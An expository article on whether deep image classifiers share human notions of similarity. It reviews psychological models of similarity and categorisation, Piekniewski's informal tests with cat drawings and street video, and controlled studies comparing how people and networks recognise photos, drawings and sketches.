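# Do deep networks classify pictures by human-like similarity? Tests with drawings, photographs, unusual viewpoints and moving objects

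## Similarity and categorisation in people and in deep networks

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to a category such as "cat" or "teapot". Since about 2012 the leading programs for this task have been deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers. They take images or video as input and learn from examples. Engineers trained and tested most older image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* that modern networks tend to outperform people on ImageNet.

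People who know cats from life and from photographs also recognise a rough doodle of a cat, a cat seen from below, and a cat visible against its background only because it moves. Many networks failed on such inputs, and critics of deep learning argued from these failures that networks lack the human notion of similarity. The argument depends on two assumptions, that people themselves classify by similarity and that similarity can be measured. Psychologists and philosophers were disputing both long before deep learning.

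### Generalisation and distance

The psychologist Roger Shepard developed the best-known mathematical account of classifying by resemblance. He treated every stimulus (a colour, a tone, a photograph of an animal) as a point in a psychological space, where the distance between two points measures how different the stimuli are for the person. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) reported that the probability of transferring a learned response from one stimulus to another decays roughly exponentially with this distance. For example, someone who has learned that one mushroom is poisonous will also avoid very similar mushrooms, but this caution fades quickly as the mushrooms become less alike.

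Researchers cannot observe the space directly, so they infer it from behaviour using multidimensional scaling. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure step by step in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*. The experimenter collects similarity ratings, or counts of confusions, for every pair of items. An algorithm then moves points around until similar items lie close together. Shepard's version assumes only that similarity drops as distance grows, so an exponential drop is an empirical finding.

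Shepard also derived an exponential curve from assumptions about what the learner knows. Shepard and Kannappan summarise the starting point in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. The learner assumes that the first stimulus lies in a "consequential" region, all of whose members share some consequence, such as being poisonous, but does not know where the region lies or how big it is. On a single dimension, if the region has length s and is equally likely to lie in any position that includes the first stimulus, the chance that it also includes a second stimulus at distance d is (s − d)/s, or zero when d exceeds s. Because the learner does not know s, it averages this chance over all possible lengths. If the lengths follow the density λ²s·exp(−λs), which makes very short and very long regions rare, the average is exactly exp(−λd). Various other assumptions give curves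 of much the same shape.

Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on photographs, 120 each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They used 214,200 existing similarity ratings and collected 390,819 new judgements from 2,406 people, who were asked how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain (fictitious) enzyme if the animal in another picture had it. Exponential curves fitted well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings. The two kinds of judgement agreed less closely with each other, correlating at 0.71 for animals and only 0.36 for vegetables, so even for the same photographs, similarity ratings are a rather loose guide to what people will infer from one to the other.

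### The generalised context model

Shepard's law concerns pairs of stimuli. To get from pairs to categories, the psychologist Robert Nosofsky proposed the generalised context model in 1986. In this model a person stores individual examples of each category and compares a new item i with all of them:

distance: d(i, j) = Σₘ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|

similarity: s(i, j) = exp(−c × d(i, j))

probability of category A: P(A | i) = (sum of s(i, j) over the stored examples of A) ÷ (sum of s(i, j) over all stored examples)

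Here xᵢₘ is the position of item i on dimension m. The attention weights wₘ add up to 1 and give each dimension its share in the comparison, while the sensitivity c sets how steeply similarity falls. (Adding up differences in this way suits dimensions that people can attend to separately. For dimensions that people perceive as a blend, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, straight-line distance fits better. Shepard's law allows for both.)

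A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose memory holds two photographs, one of a cat and one of a fire screen, the panel that stands in front of a fireplace. Pictures vary only in shape, from 0 for a cat's outline to 1 for a panel's, and in texture, from 0 for thin lines on a plain background to 1 for fur. In coordinates (shape, texture), the cat photo is at (0, 1) and the fire-screen photo is at (1, 0). A doodle of a cat has a cat's outline drawn in thin lines, so it is at (0, 0). Let c = 2.

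| Weight on shape | Weight on texture | Doodle to cat photo: distance, similarity | Doodle to fire screen: distance, similarity | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.67 | 0.8, 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.20 | 0.2, 0.67 | 0.23 |

With most of the weight on shape, the doodle is a cat with probability 0.77. Swapping the weights lowers that probability to 0.23, which makes "fire screen" the favoured answer. The stored examples, the coordinates and c are the same in both rows. For these examples, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−c(w_shape − w_texture))), so equal weights give 0.5 whatever the value of c. A larger c only strengthens an existing preference, and at c = 5 the upper row gives 0.95.

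The weights are not necessarily fixed. Nosofsky and Johansen treat similarity as a relation that changes systematically with selective attention to dimensions and with the level of sensitivity. Language seems to be one influence on this attention. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, review an experiment in which an adult points to an object and asks a young child to find "another one", or calls the object a "wug" and asks for another wug. Hearing the made-up noun made children more likely to choose by shape rather than by size or texture.

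### Objections to similarity as an explanation

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that similarity explained very little. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of a 1972 essay, Goodman (2020) argues that any two things are alike in some respect, and that any two things share as many properties as any other two. This follows if belonging to any class of things counts as a property, because in a universe of n things, any two belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes. If the universe is the three pictures of the example, the doodle and the cat photo share two properties, since both belong to the class of just those two pictures and to the class of all three. The doodle and the fire-screen photo also share two, so counting shared properties cannot show that the doodle is more like the cat photo. Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" is a similar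 result for predicates. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, considers ways to avoid it, including questioning the theorem's assumptions about infinity and accepting only a sparse stock of properties.

Goodman considered counting only the important properties, but objected that importance shifts with the situation. At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passenger about its destination. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquids and a third holds a bright red one. The colourless liquids are water and hydrochloric acid, and the red one is water with vegetable dye. The colourless pair look alike, but for a thirsty person the important similarity is between the two glasses of water. Once someone names the respect that matters, the word "similar" becomes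 superfluous, because to call two things similar in being red is just to call them both red.

Goodman also applied the complaint to laboratory experiments. He argued that psychologists' maps of sensory qualities create a measure of similarity more than they reflect one, because nobody can say which conditions of ordinary life the experimental conditions represent.

Medin and colleagues took these objections seriously but replied that the respects in which people compare things are not arbitrary. Raters agree with one another fairly well, and the process of comparison itself helps to settle which properties count. Judgements change with context, but in ways one can study. For example, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the experimenter had mentioned pets than when there was no context. Medin and colleagues also gave the critics a good counterargument. Experimenters and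 participants may share the same natural constraints, a "hidden contract" that gives similarity a stability it does not have in itself. That worry grows when one of the participants is a machine, because a network may not work under the same constraints as the people who designed the test.

The psychologist Amos Tversky objected to modelling similarity as geometric distance, which is the same in both directions. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) showed that judged similarity depends on the direction of the comparison. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. When other students rated 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, they judged the less prominent country, on average, to be more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. Likewise, people will say that a portrait resembles its sitter but find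 it odd to say the reverse.

Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, replaces points with sets of features:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features of a and b, f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are the weights on the features they share, those only a has and those only b has. If α is greater than β, the distinctive features of the first item in a comparison count for more than those of the second. A doodle of a cat has few features that the cat lacks, while the cat has many that the doodle lacks, so the doodle is more like the cat than the cat is like the doodle.

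Tversky also reported that similarity depends on the other items in view. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% of participants picked Sweden as most similar to Austria and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Tversky argued that including Norway makes it natural to divide the countries into Nordic and non-Nordic, which groups Austria with Hungary. In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) repeated the experiments with larger samples and found the same pattern, but the effect was smaller. They then tested another explanation, that Norway draws choices away from Sweden because the two countries are similar. When participants ranked all the options, which prevents similar options from splitting the choices, the pooled effect shrank from 0.23 to 0.09 standard deviations and was not statistically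 distinguishable from zero.

Evidence for context effects also comes from other designs. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found a pattern of judgements that no single set of distances can produce: a target is more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A.

Attention weights answer part of the case against similarity. They supply the respects Goodman said were missing by specifying how much each dimension counts, and a dimension with zero weight drops out of the comparison however many properties go with it. The pilot and the passenger can share one space but weight its dimensions differently, and a change of context becomes a change of weights. Born and colleagues credit Nosofsky with showing that geometric similarity with such weights can match human judgements extremely well. Fixed weights cannot produce asymmetry,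 though, because |x − y| equals |y − x|. To account for it, a geometric model has to let the weights depend on which item comes first, or add some other term. The formulas also do not explain where weights come from. Researchers often estimate them from the same kind of behaviour that the model should explain, which is close to what Goodman complained of.

### How a deep network classifies an image

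A network starts from pixels, a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Near the end stands the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole image. In AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 started the present era, the last hidden layer gives a list of 4,096. The final layer holds one further list of weights for each class. It multiplies that list with the embedding entry by entry and adds up the products, which yields a score for the class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

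scoreₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ

pₖ = exp(scoreₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

Here z is the embedding, wₖ the weights for class k, and bₖ a constant that makes the class more or less likely whatever the image. During training an algorithm adjusts the weights in every layer, a little at a time, to give the correct class a higher probability. *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2018) describes the usual ImageNet training set as having 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, 120 of which are breeds of dog. The labels don't indicate that a cat is more like a dog than like a fire screen. The softmax probabilities always add up to 1 over the listed classes, so the network can't abstain, even when the picture is a doodle.

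Such a system has its own similarity in the sense that its embeddings are points in a space, and we can measure how close any two are. Peterson and colleagues used the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and ordinary distance gave them essentially the same results. The class score is also an inner product, and when the lists have a fixed geometric length, a higher inner product means a shorter distance. The doodle example has the same form as a softmax. With scores of −0.4 for "cat" and −1.6 for "fire screen", which are the two distances times −c, the softmax again gives "cat" a probability of 0.77. The network still differs from Nosofsky's model in two ways. It keeps one list of weights per class instead of every example, and its dimensions come from training, so they need not have names.

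This similarity matches human similarity better for some kinds of object than for others. In Peterson and colleagues' study, the best of several networks accounted for 58% of the variance in people's similarity ratings for animals and 19% for furniture. Giving each of the network's dimensions its own weight, fitted to human ratings much as psychologists fit attention weights, raised the figures to 84% and 67%. A control version of the cross-validation gave lower figures of 74% and 35%. Part of the mismatch therefore came from how the dimensions were weighted, and the network already contained some of the information that people use.

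A standard embedding also stays the same whatever other images are shown. Born and colleagues give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With a deer as context, people pick the canoe as the odd one out. Born and colleagues' context-free model picked the dog, since the other two are vehicles. Letting the context image change the weighting of the embedding improved predictions of human choices by up to 15%.

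Networks differ in architecture and in what they learn from. A convolutional network (CNN), such as AlexNet, applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a filter for vertical edges can detect them anywhere. Later layers combine the results over wider areas. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, even distant ones. A vision-language model learns from images together with text. CLIP, an influential early example, has one encoder for images and another for captions. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image with CLIP, one embeds phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the one whose embedding is nearest to the image's. Chat models that accept pictures pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which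 replies in words. These categories overlap, since the image encoder in a vision-language model may be a CNN or a ViT.

Much of the dispute concerns out-of-distribution images, meaning images of a kind that was absent or rare in a model's training data. Whether an image is out of distribution therefore depends on the model. A pencil doodle is far out of distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, but it may be ordinary for a vision-language model trained on a large part of the web, where captioned drawings are plentiful. In that case, the model's success on the doodle is weaker evidence of a human-like ability to generalise.

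### Three meanings of "human-like similarity"

In the simplest sense, a network is human-like if it is as accurate as people when pictures are changed in the same way. To test this, researchers take photographs that both people and the network name correctly, blur them or turn them into sketches, and check whether the network's accuracy falls further than people's. Critics originally complained of this larger drop, and it is the easiest difference to measure. However, comparing accuracy reveals little about how people or networks arrive at their answers.

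In a more demanding sense, a network is human-like if it makes the same errors as people. A person and a network may each get 80 pictures out of 100 right and fail on the same 20, or on 20 different ones. Error consistency (kappa) measures how far two observers are right and wrong on the same images beyond what their accuracies predict by chance. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) pairs it with a stricter measure of whether the observers gave the same wrong label to the images they both got wrong. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network labels it "fire screen", they agree under error consistency but not under the stricter measure.

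A model can be more accurate than people without making similar errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 models on gestalt grouping, the way people see separate elements as belonging together. Thirty-four answered more accurately than the human observers, but only four of these made errors as consistent with people's as one person's are with another's. All four were closed commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. Among the open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B made the most human-like errors but never reached human accuracy.

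The remaining meaning, and the closest to Shepard and Tversky, is that the network makes the same judgements of likeness as people. To test this, experimenters ask people for no labels, but have them rate pairs of pictures, arrange them on a screen, or pick the odd one out of three, and then compare their answers with distances between embeddings. A network can label pictures correctly without judging their similarity as people do. In the doodle example, an observer with weights of 0.8 on shape and 0.2 on texture answers "cat" with probability 0.77, and an observer with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 does so with probability 0.60. "Cat" is the most likely answer for both, but the similarity of the doodle to the cat photo is 0.67 for the first observer and 0.45 for the second. Capable vision models can differ from people in this way. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction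 Levels* (2024), models that had not been adjusted towards human judgements did poorly on almost every set of human similarity data.

A model's close match to human similarity judgements does not predict a close match on other measures. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compared the rankings of 42 models on many measures of resemblance to humans and other primates. Agreement with people on the odd-one-out task correlated more strongly with measures of fit to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with the other behavioural measures.

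## Home-made tests with cat drawings and street video

In 2016 Filip Piekniewski, who worked on robot vision at Brain Corporation in San Diego, published two blog posts in which he made the sceptical argument plainly. He ran his own films and drawings through networks that anyone could download. The posts are informal demonstrations, but other researchers later tested several of their claims under controlled conditions.

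### Street and office videos

The first post, *Just how close are we to solving vision?* (2016), was a reply to press reports of "superhuman" computer vision. Piekniewski filmed a street and some office corridors and ran the films frame by frame through ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN then among the best available. He also tried VGG-16, an older CNN. Both were trained on ImageNet.

The program labelled the whole frame and then three crops of it, from left to right. Piekniewski made two versions of each film, one showing every label with a confidence of 0.2 or more and one showing only labels at 0.6 or more. Confidence is the softmax probability, so at most five labels can reach 0.2 for any one image, and only one can reach 0.6.

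Piekniewski found that the labels often caught the gist of a scene but often got the details badly wrong. He agreed that a network trained on kerbs and street signs would do better, but he objected to the kind of mistake, which he called "completely ridiculous to humans". He was claiming that networks make different errors from people, not only more of them. This claim is still an impression, because he did not count the errors and nobody labelled the same frames under the same rules.

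Some of the absurd labels probably came from the set-up, because the network can't abstain and so gives a wrong label whenever none of the 1,000 fits. Framing also matters. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, reanalysed photographs of objects in daily-life situations and found that networks did around 20–30% better on the isolated object than on the whole scene. They still did poorly on the isolated objects, so framing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

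Piekniewski's account of the "superhuman" scores is more convincing. ImageNet has so many breeds of dog that an ordinary person can't name half of them, so a network trained on the breeds will beat people on those pictures. That is little evidence of how well it would recognize objects on a street. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) also notes that non-experts can't be expected to tell apart the collection's 24 breeds of terrier.

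### The cat drawings

For the second post, Piekniewski drew four cats from a photo: an "abstract cat", a rough sketch, a less rough sketch, and the best cat he could manage. He made a fifth picture by inverting the best cat to white lines on black. ImageNet has no general class for cats, so he counted any of its five domestic kinds (tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese, Egyptian) as a success.

VGG-16 failed on the abstract cat. Its nearest label was "fire screen", the one used in the earlier worked example. It labelled the best cat "Egyptian cat" with a confidence of only 0.05, level with "zebra" and "triceratops". ResNet-50 did worse on the same drawing, giving 0.74 to "dalmatian" and 0.04 to "Egyptian cat", and it labelled the inverted version "jaguar" at 0.28. To check that his own code wasn't at fault, Piekniewski also uploaded the pictures to Clarifai, a commercial recognition service.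 Clarifai missed the abstract cat and the rough sketches, returned "cat" as its seventh keyword for the best drawing, and failed on the inverted one.

Five classes share the probability for domestic cats, so the figure of 0.05 for a single label can understate the total. In VGG-16 no label scored above about 0.05, so the five cat classes together had at most about 0.25. In ResNet-50 "dalmatian" left only 0.26 for all other labels. Neither network therefore gave the best drawing much more than a one-in-four chance of being a cat.

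Piekniewski then took a cat photo from the internet, cut it into pieces and moved the pieces apart. ResNet-50 still labelled the result "tabby", with a confidence of 0.91.

### The argument

Piekniewski concluded that human vision and deep networks generalise in completely different directions. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who know cats recognise a doodle of a cat without having trained on doodles.
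2. Networks that have learned cats from photographs do not recognise the doodle.
3. The same kind of network does recognise a cat photo in displaced pieces, where the fur is intact and the outline is gone.
4. The new images to which a learner extends a category show what it treats as similar to the old ones.
5. So people and networks treat different things as similar. People can go by contour alone, and networks go by texture.

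He didn't state the fourth step, but without it the argument is only about labels. He also concluded more broadly that the prevailing approach to computer vision was "likely fundamentally flawed".

Piekniewski conceded that a network trained specifically on sketches could do much better, though he expected this to be rather hard because sketches offer so few features. *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* (2015) had already described a network trained on sketches that beat human recognition by 1.8% on a large benchmark of drawings. But he thought such successes were beside the point, because people get from cats to doodles of cats effortlessly, and a network that first has to study sketches has not made that step. The reply is fair, but it depends almost entirely on the premise that people do this effortlessly, and his only evidence for that was that his two-year-old daughter "had no doubts" about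 the abstract cat.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a person shown the cut-up photo would probably also call it a cat. The picture shows that ResNet-50 can recognize a cat without its outline, but because Piekniewski didn't test any people, it doesn't show that the network differs from them. Showing a difference requires images in which shape and texture suggest different answers, which later experimenters made.

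The conclusion also doesn't follow from the fourth step. In the worked example of the doodle, moving weight from shape to texture was enough to change the label from "cat" to "fire screen". A failure on doodles could therefore mean that a network weights its dimensions differently, which is a much smaller fault than having no human-like notion of similarity. The wrong labels also suggest this, since dalmatians and zebras are black-and-white animals and a jaguar is a cat. Piekniewski's scoring counts "jaguar" and "triceratops" as equally wrong, so it discards the information about resemblance that the argument needs.

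### The proposed remedy

Piekniewski blamed the way networks learn. Piekniewski, Laurent and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network* that ImageNet's pictures of an "airplane" include a cockpit, the view from a cabin window and the snacks on board. Nobody could group these pictures by looks alone, and the researchers suspected that a large network simply memorises them.

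Their alternative was the Predictive Vision Model, which learns from video. Each of its many small units takes in part of the signal, compresses it and predicts its own next input. The units learn from the difference between the prediction and the actual input, so the model needs no labels at this stage. Units also receive signals from their neighbours and from higher levels. They hoped that a system trained to predict how a ball will look as it rolls into shadow would learn which changes in appearance leave the object the same.

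The team tested the model on tracking a green ball, a stop sign and a face (Piekniewski, 2017, in the talk *Predictive Vision Model*). The model did as well as the leading tracking programs or better. It did not classify drawings, and Piekniewski admitted in the cat post that he could not yet show it generalising in the way his own test required. The idea that prediction could solve the doodle problem was therefore a conjecture.

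### What a fair test has to control

A proper experiment has to control the drawings, the labels, the human comparison and what each side has seen before.

Five pictures by one artist are too few, because results can vary greatly from one drawing to the next. *SEA* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how efficiently sketches convey their subject, reports a classifier's results for four sketches of a giraffe in order of increasing detail. The classifier assigned the right answer probabilities of 0.00, 0.93, 0.38 and 0.99. Anyone who had tried only the first sketch or only the last would have reached a confident but wrong conclusion. A fair test needs many drawings of each category by many people.

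A home-made test should also vary the width and colour of the lines. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed line figures from open ones. It scored 99.95% on figures like those in training, but fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines. People scored about 88% with black lines and 91% with white ones. A network's failure on a cat drawing may therefore have as much to do with how the lines are drawn as with what they depict.

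ImageNet's labels are poorly suited to scoring these tests. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that "tabby" and "tiger cat" overlap in definition, that many pictures labelled "tiger cat" are of tigers, and that black cats have no class of their own. In the paper's test, a modern vision-language model gave the same label to only 6.9% of the training images labelled "tiger cat". The experimenter should decide in advance which labels count as "cat", add up their probabilities, and give people the same list of answers as the network. A "none of these" option would help both the people and the network.

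Researchers have to measure the human baseline, because one child's confidence about one drawing, reported by her father, doesn't tell us how often children or adults get such drawings right. The result also depends heavily on the question, since "Is this a cat?" is far easier than choosing among 1,000 names. *Constructing a Norm for Children's Scientific Drawing* (2025) describes a small comparison of the right kind, in which 45 adults and a language model judged the same 27 children's drawings and roughly agreed on 85% of them. The experimenters used only three drawings per theme because people who see more begin to guess from the earlier ones, which the model could not do. *BabyVision* (2026) tested children as well, on basic visual tasks such as tracking and telling shapes apart. In its pilot, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored about 20% below six-year-olds.

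Viewing conditions also affect comparisons between people and networks. People who see a picture for a fraction of a second are doing a different task from people who can study it, and a network has no direct equivalent of viewing time. In one case study, Funke and colleagues found that a previously reported difference between people and networks disappeared once they made the conditions more equal.

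Past experience is the hardest factor to control and the most important for this argument. A two-year-old has usually seen drawings of cats in picture books and heard an adult name them. Such a child has had some training on drawings, while ResNet-50 had almost none. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimate that only around 1% of ImageNet's training pictures are drawings, paintings or other renditions.

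Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much a network's recognition of drawings depends on seeing them in training, an experiment that would be hard to do with children. They trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images and another on the same number of images, 13 million of which were renditions such as drawings. On test sets containing only renditions, the first model scored 17.8% and the second 40.8%, while their scores on natural images were almost the same. Most of the ability therefore came from having seen such pictures, which supports Piekniewski's second premise for a far larger training set than ImageNet. Training on natural images also carries over to drawings to some extent, since 17.8% is well above guessing.

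### Later tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a well-documented rerun of the test with the five drawings on current models. A success would now mean little, because Piekniewski's cats have been online for about ten years. He advised always testing with new pictures, since anything on the internet is already in the training set or soon will be.

Others have run larger tests of this kind. *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023) introduced a set of pictures that includes abstract and artistic images of familiar things, such as cows and cats. As Piekniewski did, it tested both downloadable models and commercial services, and it found accuracy far below the usual ImageNet scores. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports that an early CLIP model correctly names 64.4% of ImageNet's photographs but only 44.2% of sketches from the same 1,000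 classes.

Chat models can do much of what the networks of 2016 could not. Park and colleagues had 12 volunteers, none of them art students, draw objects from 300 classes, taking 60 to 80 seconds per drawing. They kept a drawing only if GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, named the object in its caption, and they collected 23,100 drawings this way. The collection doesn't show how often GPT-4o failed, because the volunteers redrew any it didn't recognise.

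Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) are less impressed. In *O3SLM*, they write that large vision-language models still perform poorly on hand-drawn sketches, and they attribute this to the lack of large training sets that combine sketches, photographs and text. This is close to Piekniewski's concession, except that they treat more sketches as the solution.

Tests of chat models also need a control that tests of the 2016 networks did not, because chat models can sometimes answer from the wording of the question alone. Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, gave nine models a sketch, the object's name and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked in what order someone had drawn the parts. The answers often matched human habits. But by blanking the sketch, withholding it or swapping in the wrong one, the experimenters traced this knowledge of drawing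 order to the language model rather than the sketch.

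## Recognising drawings and sketches

TU-Berlin, the first large collection of sketches, appeared in 2012 and holds 20,000 sketches of 250 kinds of object. *A Lightweight Convolutional Neural Network for Real-Time Recognition of Hand-Drawn Geometric Shapes* (Abdullah, 2026) reports that people named 73% of the sketches correctly, while a program that learned from counts of small local patterns named 56%. Sketch-a-Net, the network trained on sketches, passed the human score on the same collection in 2015.

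A human score of 73% shows that recognising sketches is far from effortless. The score depends as much on the people who drew the sketches as on the people who looked at them, since some drawings of a camel don't look like a camel to anyone. It also doesn't show how the ability arises. Mukherjee and Rogers (2025), in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, write that people see the resemblance between drawings and real objects early in life and without special training. Long and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings of visual concepts*, ran guessing games at a kiosk in a children's museum and found that children keep getting better at recognising each other's drawings throughout childhood.

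### Photos, drawings and sketches of the same objects

Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, tested how much recognition suffers when a photo becomes a drawing, which TU-Berlin can't show because it has no matching photographs. They took photos of 42 objects, half natural and half man-made, and removed the backgrounds. A professional artist then made two more versions of each object. The "drawings" kept the contours of the photo but changed its colour and texture drastically. The "sketches" left out more detail and distorted some outlines and proportions.

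In an online experiment, 480 people gave one-word names to the pictures. Each person saw only one kind of picture, so nobody could recognise a sketch from having just seen the photo. The network was VGG-16 with its usual ImageNet training, one of the two networks that Piekniewski had tried. Singer and colleagues scored it generously, counting any breed as correct for the category "dog", for example.

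| | Photos | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet photos with altered textures | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet and then on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |

People did almost as well on drawings as on photos. The ImageNet network's accuracy dropped from 79% on photos to 14% on drawings (six out of 42), and it got only one sketch right. Piekniewski's first two premises therefore held in a controlled test for this network and for adults, although the question of what the adults had seen before remains open.

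Singer and colleagues next recorded the pattern of activity that each picture produced in each layer of the network. For every pair of objects, they computed how different the two patterns were, separately for photos, drawings and sketches. The 42 objects gave 861 pairs for each kind of picture. If the network represents drawings as it represents photos, pairs that differ a lot as photos should also differ a lot as drawings, and the two lists of differences should correlate.

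The correlation between photos and drawings was low in the raw pixels. It rose through the network until the fourth of its five blocks of convolutional layers, then fell sharply towards the output. The correlation between photos and sketches rose and fell in the same way but was lower, and it was close to zero just before the final layer. Drawings and sketches, however, stayed similar to each other throughout the network.

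In an untrained copy of VGG-16 with random weights, photos and drawings also became more alike in the early and middle layers, so part of the effect comes from passing an image through many layers of filters. But the similarity did not collapse in the late layers, as it did in the trained network. Training on photographs had therefore improved the match in some of the earlier layers and removed much of it in the later ones.

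### How a network can represent a drawing well and still mislabel it

The late layers still held some information about what the drawings showed. When Singer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's activity for some of the drawings, it could sort other drawings into natural and man-made things. The distances between drawings were also somewhat related to how similar people judged the same drawings to be. Yet a classifier trained on the activity for photos did no better than chance on drawings. The information was in a form that the network's final layer, which had been trained only on photos, could not use.

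Suppose, for example, that an embedding has two numbers, and the final layer computes its scores with the weights (1, 0) for "cat", (−1, 0) for "teapot" and (0, 1) for "fire screen". Suppose also that turning any photo into a drawing adds 3 to the second number, because thin lines on a plain background raise it.

| Picture | Embedding | "Cat" score | "Teapot" score | "Fire screen" score | Label |
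|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0 | cat |
| Teapot photo | (−2, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0 | teapot |
| Cat drawing | (2, 3) | 2 | −2 | 3 | fire screen |
| Teapot drawing | (−2, 3) | −2 | 2 | 3 | fire screen |

The cat and the teapot are 4 apart as photos and 4 apart as drawings, so comparing only these distances would show a perfect match. But the network mislabels both drawings, and "fire screen" gets a softmax probability of 0.73 for the cat drawing. Subtracting 3 from the "fire screen" score would correct both labels without changing the embeddings.

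In the example, a rule that separates cat photos from teapot photos also works on the drawings, but in the real network, VGG-16, the classifier for natural and man-made things did not carry over to the drawings. The network's representations of the drawings had therefore shifted in ways that also affected how it told objects apart. Near the output, the pattern of distances had changed as well.

If the problem lies mainly in the late layers, retraining only those layers should fix it. Singer and colleagues froze the first four blocks and retrained the rest on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of about 51,000 drawings, roughly 50 for each ImageNet class. The network had already been trained on about 25 times as many photographs. Accuracy on the drawings rose from 14% to 79%, with no loss on photographs. The features that the frozen blocks had learned from photographs were therefore good enough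 for recognising careful line drawings once the later layers were retrained.

Training on photos with altered textures, which made shape a better guide to the right answer, also helped. A version of VGG-16 trained this way reached 50% on drawings without having trained on any.

Sketches remained hard for every version of the network. Retraining raised the score from 2% to only 21%, and with 42 pictures even that rise was not statistically reliable. Singer and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have been retrained on the wrong kind of picture, since ImageNet-Sketch consists mostly of detailed drawings. Or rough sketches may require some processing of overall shape that standard CNNs lack. Their data don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters to the sceptical argument because only the second would be a fault in the network itself.

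### Sketches with more and less detail

In *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of detail in sketches by limiting the time for drawing. They showed 5,563 people photos of objects from 128 categories and gave them 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds for each sketch, which produced about 90,000 sketches. In another experiment, 1,709 people identified 8,192 of the sketches by typing their answers, and could choose from 1,854 names.

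Viewers found the SEVA sketches very difficult to name. Only 3% of the labels were correct for four-second sketches, and 20% for those that took up to 32 seconds. These figures are much lower than the 90% for Singer and colleagues' sketches, but the tasks were very different. Most people who drew for SEVA used a mouse or trackpad, and the list of names was long. Viewers could also offer up to five guesses per sketch, all of which seem to count in the score.

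Because so many answers were wrong, SEVA looks at how the answers spread as well as at how many were right. Its measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to label i. H is zero if everyone says "lion" and 0.69, using natural logarithms, if half say "lion" and half say "dog". It grows as the answers scatter over more labels. A third measure is how close in meaning the wrong answers were to the right one, as "tiger" is to "lion". When a sketch had taken longer to draw, people's answers scattered less and their wrong answers were closer in meaning to the right one.

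Mukherjee and colleagues compared these answers with those of 17 networks, most trained on ImageNet. They fitted a new final layer to each network using labelled sketches, so SEVA does not test whether recognition carries over from photos without training on sketches. The networks also had only 128 labels to choose from, which makes it unfair to compare their accuracy directly with people's. The researchers therefore asked whether networks and people found the same kinds of sketch difficult, such as lions drawn in four seconds, and whether both gave widely varying answers to the same kinds.

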